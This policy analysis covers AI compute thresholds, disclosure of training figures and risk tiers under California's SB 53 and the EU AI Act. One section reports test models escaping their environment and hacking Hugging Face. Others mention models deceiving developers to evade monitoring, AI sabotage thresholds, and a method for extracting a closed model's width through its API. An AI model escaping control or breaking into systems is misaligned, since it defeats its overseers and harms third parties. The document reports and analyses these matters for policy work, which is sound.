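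*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold, based on how much compute developers are likely to have and how they might divide it among training runs.

| Threshold | Forecast number of models |
|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

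The first two ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and the third is a range of yearly median forecasts. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models above each fixed threshold to rise every year. The relative threshold would give regulators a much steadier workload.

Regulators may be able to handle even the higher forecast numbers of models. A few companies will probably train many of them, and a regulator can examine a company's testing methods once and apply what it learns to several releases. But the forecasts cover only the number of models above the threshold, not how many of them will be dangerous. A regulator could have 300 models above 10^25 FLOP to oversee and still miss a dangerous one.

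Old models add to the number above a compute threshold without necessarily adding to the risk. Llama 3.1 405B is now well behind the frontier, but its training compute will always be above 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold. The longer that threshold stays the same, the more models will exceed it without meeting the Act's standard for high-impact capabilities, which is to match the most advanced models.

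A relative threshold avoids this problem, but it relies on the most capable models being the ones trained with the most compute. If one developer trains a model with far more compute than the rest, the threshold rises, and models that other developers trained more efficiently with less compute can fall below it.

### Frontier models below California's threshold

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

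These models are probably the most important ones that a threshold of 10^26 operations is known to miss. If McCandlish counted compute the way California does, they are not frontier models under SB 53, though they were among the best in the world when Anthropic released them. A first filter is meant to catch models with unprecedented abilities because nobody knows yet what they can do, even though advancing the frontier doesn't prove that a model is dangerous.

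McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which ones were below the threshold or by how much. A slightly lower threshold would cover a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A model at 2 × 10^25 would be a much more serious problem for California's threshold, though it would still be above the European one. Anthropic had a reason to publicise that some models were below the threshold, since it was arguing for a lower one, but a lower threshold would also bring its own models under the rules.

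The practical effect in California is smaller than you would expect from the number of missed models, because a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP still counts as a frontier developer and must publish its overall safety plan if its revenue is high enough. Duties that apply to individual frontier models, such as reporting on each release and reporting incidents, can lapse. A developer that never crossed the threshold would have no duties, however capable its models were.

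The disclosure also weakens the argument that a threshold is hard to evade. Anthropic stayed below 10^26 FLOP without having to accept weaker models, and there is no sign that it was trying to stay under the limit. If efficient methods and post-training can keep an ordinary commercial release below the threshold, a developer that wanted to avoid regulation could probably do the same.

### The Hugging Face break-in

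In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered the disclosure rules in SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI made the hack public itself. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

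It would be easy to take this as a failure of the compute threshold. The phrase more naturally refers to the law's definition of a reportable incident, however, and that definition was probably enough to exclude the hack. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which fall into four groups:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
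- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must involve certain conduct by the model. Skadden's summary lists expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evading the control of the developer or user, and carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

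The hack resembles two of those kinds of conduct, since the models left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. But there is no sign that it killed or injured anyone, or caused damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth group is the closest match, but whether the hack belongs there depends on whether the models deceived OpenAI, what the test was designed to provoke and how much the behaviour revealed about catastrophic risk.

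The compute threshold may also have excluded the incident. OpenAI has not published the two models' training compute, so nobody outside the company can check whether they exceeded 10^26 FLOP. But if the harm was too small for SB 53 to require a report, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have made no difference. The case is therefore very weak evidence about how well compute sorts models by risk, though it is a good reason to think SB 53 defines incidents too narrowly.

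OpenAI's response supports the same conclusion. In August it asked California to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The proposal would define such incidents by what a model does, including getting past another organisation's security in a way that could expose confidential information, so developers could report them without waiting for deaths or enormous losses.

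Newsom then ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, which led to the November report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the report's main recommendations. The state would broaden incident reporting, require independent testing during training as well as before and after release, gain the power to order a shutdown in an emergency, and set baseline standards for all AI companies. None of these recommendations would change the compute threshold, but standards for all companies would make it less important.

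Which companies SB 53 should cover is still an open question. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, includes it among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic wants a federal law with a lower compute threshold than California's. In June 2026 it published a framework that would let the government block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

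A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with some congressional offices leaked in October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, describing the bill as a translation of the framework into legislative language.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued on 30 November that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used for leading models. He argued that smaller developers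 would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more advanced systems, and that large laboratories could absorb those costs more easily.

Under the framework as The Next Web describes it, most companies that could cross a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be exempt because of their size. A startup with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would not be covered even if it trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. If the 10^25 threshold were the only test, the objection would be strong, because many companies could pay the roughly $14 million for the final run.

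Sacks's word "eventually" matters because more companies will earn $500 million from AI as the industry grows, and Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that models above 10^25 FLOP will become common. A company could then meet both tests with a product well behind the frontier. Legislators could address this by raising the revenue and spending limits as the industry grows, without having to raise the compute threshold.

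Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 FLOP would have a serious drawback, because it would miss some leading models. If McCandlish is right, even a threshold of 10^26 would leave out most of the Claude models released in 2026, and a higher one would leave out at least as many. On the evidence so far, 10^25 is the better first filter for identifying capable models. Keeping the duties light until a model's test results justify more would address Sacks's concern better than raising the threshold.

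A company-size test can also miss capable models, because revenue and research spending reflect a company's ability to pay and are only loosely related to what its models can do. A small laboratory might match an older frontier model by using better methods or learning from that model's outputs, then publish the parameters for anyone to download and earn very little from them. Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt the laboratory whatever the compute threshold was.

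### What goes into the count

All of these thresholds require agreement on which compute to count. The EU counts pretraining and other compute used to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. SB 53 counts the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They point out that established scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, and that counting fine-tuning would require constant recalculation because other companies may fine-tune a released model many times. They also found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent apart from one small robotics model. This last reason has weakened since 2024 because developers now use more compute for reinforcement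 learning.

Whether a model near the threshold crosses it can depend on which compute is counted. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a model, 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and 1 × 10^24 to generate training text with a second model that took 5 × 10^25 to train.

| What the regulator counts | Total | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
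| Generated training text as well | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training of the second model as well | 6.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

Reuse raises a further problem when one company modifies another's model. If the original training compute counts toward the second company's total, a startup that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a very large open model could acquire a frontier developer's duties. If it doesn't count, a company could greatly improve a model just below the threshold without either company exceeding it. SB 53 adds the original run to the changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so it is somewhat unclear whether a startup that only fine-tunes another company's model is covered. If it is, the revenue test would at least limit its duties.

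Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This threshold protects small companies well, but much less compute can change a model's capabilities a great deal. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on V3 took under 4 per cent of the pretraining time, so another company could have made the same large gain in mathematics without taking on a provider's duties.

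Distillation is even harder to capture. A teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7.4 × 10^20 FLOP to generate 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data therefore hardly changes the student's total. Counting all of the teacher's training compute would raise the total greatly, but by the same amount whether the student learned from a few thousand examples or from billions of tokens.

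Under the version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model would also count as a frontier model if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. At the prices used above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining run took. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student model on 10 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 2,000 times less, so the law would not have covered most distilled models of that kind.

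## Whether these figures are commercially sensitive

Nobody can say how well compute thresholds sort today's best models, partly because developers keep these figures secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training compute, hardware, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. Less than three years earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3's parameter count, token count, learning rates and batch sizes.

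Companies still argue that these figures are commercially sensitive. When Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, he called sharing such figures "costly".

### What a rival could learn

Developers pay for many experiments before they settle on a design. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best balance between parameters and tokens, and after they published it, any developer could use it for free. A company that sees the parameter and token counts of a successful new model gets the result of a similar search without paying for it. Step Law's formulas for the learning rate and batch size took about 3,700 training runs. Khatri and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning took more than 400,000 processor-hours, or about $800,000 at $2 an hour. Frontier developers probably spend far more, because they test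 their methods on larger models.

Architecture can be just as revealing. If a rival learned that a leading model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, it would know that such a design works at full scale and could skip the more cautious versions it had planned to try first.

A compute figure reveals how efficient a developer is. If a company used 10^26 FLOP to train a model and a competitor discloses that it matched that model with 10^25, the company and its investors learn that a tenfold saving is possible. This might justify a search for better methods that the company would otherwise have abandoned.

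A rival can use a model's active parameter count to estimate the cost of serving customers. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10^16 operations to read a million tokens of input, which costs about 10 cents at the chip speed and price used earlier. Generating tokens costs more because it uses the chips less efficiently, but a rival could still estimate the developer's profit margin and how far it could undercut the developer's price.

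These harms are real, but they vary a lot between figures. From a compute total, a rival can learn that a better method exists but not what it is. Exact settings reveal more about the method, but they may not suit a different design. Step Law's learning rate was 2.6 times the one DeepSeek chose for V3. The information also loses value quickly. If efficiency triples every year, a two-year-old recipe needs about nine times as much compute as the best current one.

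### What the law protects

Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that almost any business information can be a trade secret in the United States if the company keeps it secret and it is commercially valuable because it is secret. Architecture, training data, compute and knowledge of what doesn't work can all qualify, as can the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability.

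The parameter count of a downloadable model fails the first condition, since anyone can count the parameters. The training compute of a closed model might meet both conditions, if the developer could show that competitors would gain from knowing it. The information's usefulness to the public is not part of the test.

A government can still require a company to disclose a trade secret, but the company may argue that this takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish pesticide data. It held that Monsanto had a valid claim for data it submitted while the government promised secrecy, but not for data it submitted after that promise ended. Such a case therefore depends largely on whether the company could reasonably expect secrecy when it invested.

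Companies can sometimes block disclosure even if the government never explicitly promised secrecy. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products, because tobacco companies had traditionally been allowed by law to keep them secret. Hattingh concludes that states should limit secrecy about AI early, before companies can claim to have relied on it.

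Hattingh was writing about transparency bills in four states, including California and New York. As drafted in September 2025, all four let developers redact from their published safety plans anything they considered necessary to protect trade secrets, and none included a procedure for challenging a redaction. He would forbid redacting information that the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and would let the state's attorney general contest doubtful trade-secret claims. That seems a sensible compromise, because companies could still protect most of their secrets but would have to defend the important redactions.

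### The case over California's training-data law

A lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, is now testing some of these arguments. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary includes where the data came from, whether any of it is synthetic, and how many data points there are, which developers can give as a range. The law doesn't require developers to disclose parameter counts, training compute or training settings.

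xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law at the end of December 2025. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments.

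On 5 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* (2026) stresses that he found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not rule that the law was constitutional. To succeed on the property claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was a trade secret. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes the claim as too abstract.

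The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit. On 22 July, the Knight Institute filed a brief supporting the law, arguing that transparency laws can break large companies' monopoly on information about their systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The appeal was still pending that month, and CAIDP expected an opinion later in the year (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

A ruling for California would not settle whether a state could demand compute figures. A compute figure reveals less about a developer's methods than a description of its data does, so it should be easier to require. But an exact figure is also a more specific secret than xAI described, which might help a company answer the objection that its claim is too abstract.

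Hattingh (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries under AB 2013. This is some evidence that publishing a summary at that level of detail does little commercial harm, although the law required both companies to publish one and they could choose how vague to be.

### What developers publish anyway

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it also reveals the total and active parameter counts, the number of layers and the width. It can still keep the token count and training settings secret, but DeepSeek chose to publish both for V3, as did Meta for Llama 3.

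Closed developers might still lose something by publishing the same details. A company that gives its model away has already given up much of what secrecy would protect, and a company behind the frontier may gain more from attention and outside help than it loses to competitors. But DeepSeek went on to develop more leading open models after publishing detailed reports, so a company can disclose its training recipe and remain competitive.

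Open developers can also become more secretive. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model in 2025.

The best survey of these practices is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on whether they disclose 100 items. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. For some of the companies, the table shows the share of items disclosed in the three areas closest to model size and training settings.

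| Company | Model information | Data properties | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | 75% | 40% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | 75% | 20% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 38% | 15% | 26% |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only IBM and Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Five companies disclosed the size of their training data: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. Six, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, did not disclose even basic facts such as model size and architecture.

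The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers made several of the others stricter. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may see their investment in computing as an advantage worth hiding. They add that company choice must matter too, because scores vary so widely. But the two most open companies, IBM and Writer, are not typical. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million, and Writer put its model's cost at $7 million to $8 million. A single run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at the prices used earlier. The companies that disclosed their compute therefore had far less to lose than those at the frontier,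 and the models thought to have used the most compute came from the most secretive developers.

Closed companies do release sensitive information when they see a reason to. OpenAI and Anthropic published their pretraining losses in late 2026 to support their positions on how to slow AI development. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also published how it divides its compute among activities. These disclosures reveal results and priorities rather than methods, so they don't show that releasing a full list of settings would be harmless. They do show that companies will accept some commercial disadvantage to influence policy.

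### What outsiders can work out

Outsiders can sometimes recover a figure from a model's outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) worked out the width of several closed models this way. A language model's last step converts a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, into a score for every possible next token. There may be 100,000 scores, but they all depend on the same few thousand numbers. An attacker can therefore find the width by collecting the scores for many prompts and calculating how many independent quantities would produce them.

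The researchers recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, finding widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder.

Knowing the width doesn't reveal the size of the model. For a conventional dense model, Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper gives the approximation

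N ≈ 12 × layers × width².

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the formula gives 406 billion parameters, which is almost exactly right. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, so the formula gives 38 billion, which happens to be close to the active count but is about an eighteenth of the total. The attack doesn't reveal the number of layers or whether the model is a mixture of experts, so an outsider would have to guess both.

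The speed at which a model writes gives another clue to its size, because chips have to read all the active parameters from memory to write a token. Eight Nvidia H100 chips can read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If a model on those chips writes 100 tokens a second for one user, and each parameter takes up one byte, it can have at most about 270 billion active parameters. But outsiders rarely know how many chips a company uses, and some services draft several tokens at once with a smaller model, in which case this limit doesn't hold. Prices are even less reliable, because they also reflect profit margins and how many users share a chip.

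Some companies' total spending is public, but outsiders can infer little from it about any one model. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the prices used above, that would buy about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for roughly 70 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. Much of the money went to other things, such as answering customers' requests and running experiments, so the total gives only a very loose upper limit on the compute used to train a single model.

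Epoch AI combines clues like these to estimate the training compute of well-known models. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the estimates can be off by a factor of 30. If the estimate for a model is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its true compute could be anywhere from 10^24 to 9 × 10^26. The lower end is well below the European threshold and the upper end is nine times California's, so the estimate can't show which laws apply.

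Researchers have no estimate for about half of the notable models, including almost every leading model from the past year. Competitors probably know more than the public, because they know what similar training runs cost and hire one another's staff. If so, secrecy keeps more information from the public than from competitors.

### Why publish compute?

In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) argues that compute figures would show how much of AI's progress comes from hardware and how much from know-how. Hardware depends on a few chip factories, on data centres and on electricity supplies that take years to build. If most progress comes from using more hardware, those limits could slow AI down. Know-how has no comparable physical limits, so progress that depends on it could continue quickly and leave governments less time to react.

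Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers have reliable compute figures for so few models. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* made a similar point earlier and added that regular reporting would help forecast new capabilities.

With compute totals, researchers could directly measure how much better models get at the same compute, without having to guess the compute first. They could not tell from the totals alone how much of that gain came from better data, a better architecture or more reinforcement learning, each of which could progress at a different rate.

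Some of these figures would interest both the public and a company's competitors. If a company showed that it had matched a leading model with a tenth of the compute, everyone would learn that know-how had improved, but competitors would still have to find out how the company did it.

Publishing the figure would take little work because, as Ritchie points out, companies already have to track compute for regulators. A total rounded to one significant figure would be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, far better than a factor of 30, and would hide small differences in efficiency.

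### What European regulators can see

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists the technical documentation that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep. It includes:

- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- the type and origin of the data, how the provider selected and filtered it, and the number of data points;
- the compute used for training, the training time and the energy consumption.

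Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and adversarial testing. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their models pose systemic risk.

The public doesn't see this documentation. The provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities. The code of practice's *Model Documentation Form* splits the list into fields and marks which are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies that build products on the model. Under the code, the authorities must state the legal basis and purpose of a request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. The code also encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information.

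Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information and to keep it secure. The Act therefore treats commercial sensitivity mainly as a reason to limit who sees the documentation, rather than to withhold it from regulators.

The public gets a separate, much vaguer summary of the training data. The Commission's template offers three ranges for the amount of text, the highest being more than 10 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B would all be in that range, although their token counts run from 14.8 trillion to 36 trillion.

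Confidential reporting can help the public indirectly. The AI Office could compare the compute of many models with their results on hazard tests, then publish the correlation without naming the models. That would show how well compute predicts dangerous capabilities, a central question about compute thresholds that outside researchers can't currently answer. But the office would have to request the figures first, and companies would have to count compute in the same way.

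### What secrecy costs outside checking

Developers can share sensitive information confidentially with an auditor without publishing it. Anthropic has done this several times with METR. For its 2025 pilot risk report, it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out. For one external review, it also told the reviewers how much effective compute had grown between models, because part of its safety argument depended on the new model being similar to earlier ones.

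METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of this arrangement. METR used internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers.

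METR was allowed to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions. This matters more than usual because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

British MPs then asked for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* because the information was highly commercially sensitive. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

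The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, under the same title, that a good reason not to publish something does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The distinction between publishing and sharing in confidence seems right, though every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and MPs would probably need expert help to interpret the evidence.

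A companion report shows what the public can gain when an auditor sees the private figures. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

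In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was. METR's access helped the public here because METR could publish its disagreement.

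Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more systematic version for compute, in which companies would log what every computing job was for, auditors would check the logs, and the public would see only the share of compute that went to each kind of work. They estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. Nobody has tried the system yet, so this figure is a forecast, but the system would give the public audited figures without exposing individual experiments.

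### Which figures suit which audience

Regulators can't judge the sensitivity of each figure separately, because some reveal others. Pretraining compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so anyone who knows the compute and token count can estimate the active parameters. For example, a developer that published 3 × 10^24 FLOP and 14.8 trillion tokens would reveal that its model has about 34 billion active parameters. If it published the same compute but said only that it had used more than 10 trillion tokens, a rival could still work out that the model has fewer than about 50 billion.

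Training data needs the most careful treatment because it can greatly affect a model's hazardous knowledge and is also valuable to rivals. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the summaries required in California and the EU leave out important processes behind the data. For example, a broad list of sources might not show that documents had been filtered out, yet in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, removing a small share of the documents halved a model's measurable knowledge related to biological threats.

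The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence, not measurements. "Predictive value" means how much a figure helps predict dangerous capabilities, and "value to a rival" means how much a recent closed model's figure would help a competitor.

| Figure | Predictive value | Value to a rival | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Low, especially for mixture-of-experts models | Low to moderate; hints at the design and memory needs | Public, as a range; exact figure for regulators |
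| Active parameters | Moderate within one family of models, low between developers | Moderate; reveals serving costs | Regulators and auditors |
| Training tokens | Low alone, moderate with active parameters for similar data | Moderate; reveals the balance of size and data | Public, as a range; exact figure for regulators |
| Total training compute | Moderate for models of the same period, weak near a threshold | Low to moderate; reveals efficiency but not methods | Public, rounded; exact figure for regulators |
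| Reinforcement-learning compute | Moderate within one developer's models, largely untested between developers | Moderate to high while methods are changing quickly | Regulators and auditors |
| Detailed settings | Very low once size and token count are known | High for new methods, lower for standard ones | Auditors, when they need to check a particular claim |
| Data mixture and filtering | Potentially high for specific hazardous knowledge, uncertain for other abilities | High | Auditors and regulators; summary for the public |

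## What risk tiers need besides size and compute

A regulator with confidential access to all of a developer's figures would still have to decide what duties to attach to each model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using training compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and capability, which is a better proxy for risk, to determine when a developer must add safety measures. Direct risk estimates would be the best basis for that decision if anyone could make them reliably. Until then, the paper recommends using them mainly to help set the capability thresholds.

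A tiering rule could start with an easy-to-apply filter and require tests of the models it catches. It would also account for safeguards and who can use the model, and require repeat tests when something important changes.

### A cheap filter

The Claude models below California's threshold suggest that compute alone is not enough for a first filter. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

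A better filter would ask four questions and send a model for testing if any answer is yes:

- Did training take more than 10^25 FLOP, including reinforcement learning?
- Does the developer spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development?
- Does the model score within 10 points of the best model on a general index such as the ECI?
- Did the developer train it on a large amount of biological sequence data?

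Because one yes is enough, a dangerous model goes undetected only if the answer to both questions is no. Suppose the compute question misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and the capability question misses 15 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, only 3 per cent of dangerous models are missed by both. The real share would probably be higher, because both questions can easily miss a small specialised model. By contrast, the main duties in California's law and Anthropic's proposed federal rules apply only when both the training run and the company are large, so they cover fewer models than either test would alone.

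A wide filter causes more false alarms, especially among the minor models of big companies. A regulator could reduce the burden by letting a developer test the most capable model in a family and argue that the result covers the rest.

Answering the capability question requires a finished model, but ordinary benchmarks are much cheaper to run than hazard tests. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 10 points is roughly nine months of progress. *General capability and capabilities generally* objects that the spacing of such a scale depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. This matters more for measuring the speed of progress than for finding models near the top.

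The regulator could add a fixed minimum score once it knows where a hazard begins, so that dangerous models stay covered as their competitors improve. For example, if the first model to cross a hazard threshold scored 165, the filter could cover every later model that scores above 160.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Some proposals would regulate companies instead of setting thresholds for models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, and suggested annual spending on AI research and development as one possible test for which companies to cover. A developer can't escape such a rule by making one model slightly smaller, and nobody has to decide how to count the compute of a distilled model. The approach also suits duties that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting parameters from theft and controlling how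 staff use unreleased systems.

Anthropic has partly moved in this direction. Under the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company publishes a risk report on its models and actions every three to six months instead of one for each release. One of the policy's thresholds concerns the pace of AI progress, which no single model determines.

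On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met that threshold because of the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since the one to investors concerns the direction of the company's research and the other concerns a single model. A rule applied only to individual models would have missed the company's overall progress, which is the more worrying finding.

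A rule based only on company size would miss small laboratories, and it wouldn't identify which of a large company's models need safeguards. Company size is therefore a sensible basis for duties on security, incident reporting and internal use, but duties that concern a particular model should depend on what that model can do.

### Capability thresholds at the leading companies

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do and ties it to safety measures. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry body, says that this has become the most common kind of threshold in developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has four:

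- **Known chemical and biological weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- **New chemical and biological weapons:** a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.
- **Misaligned systems in important roles:** an organisation relies heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
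- **Automated research:** AI can replace a top research team or dramatically speed up its work in a field such as weapons development or AI itself.

The thresholds refer to particular people, tasks and harms, not to parameters or training compute. The third also depends on how people use the system, so the same model could meet it inside an AI company but not in a call centre.

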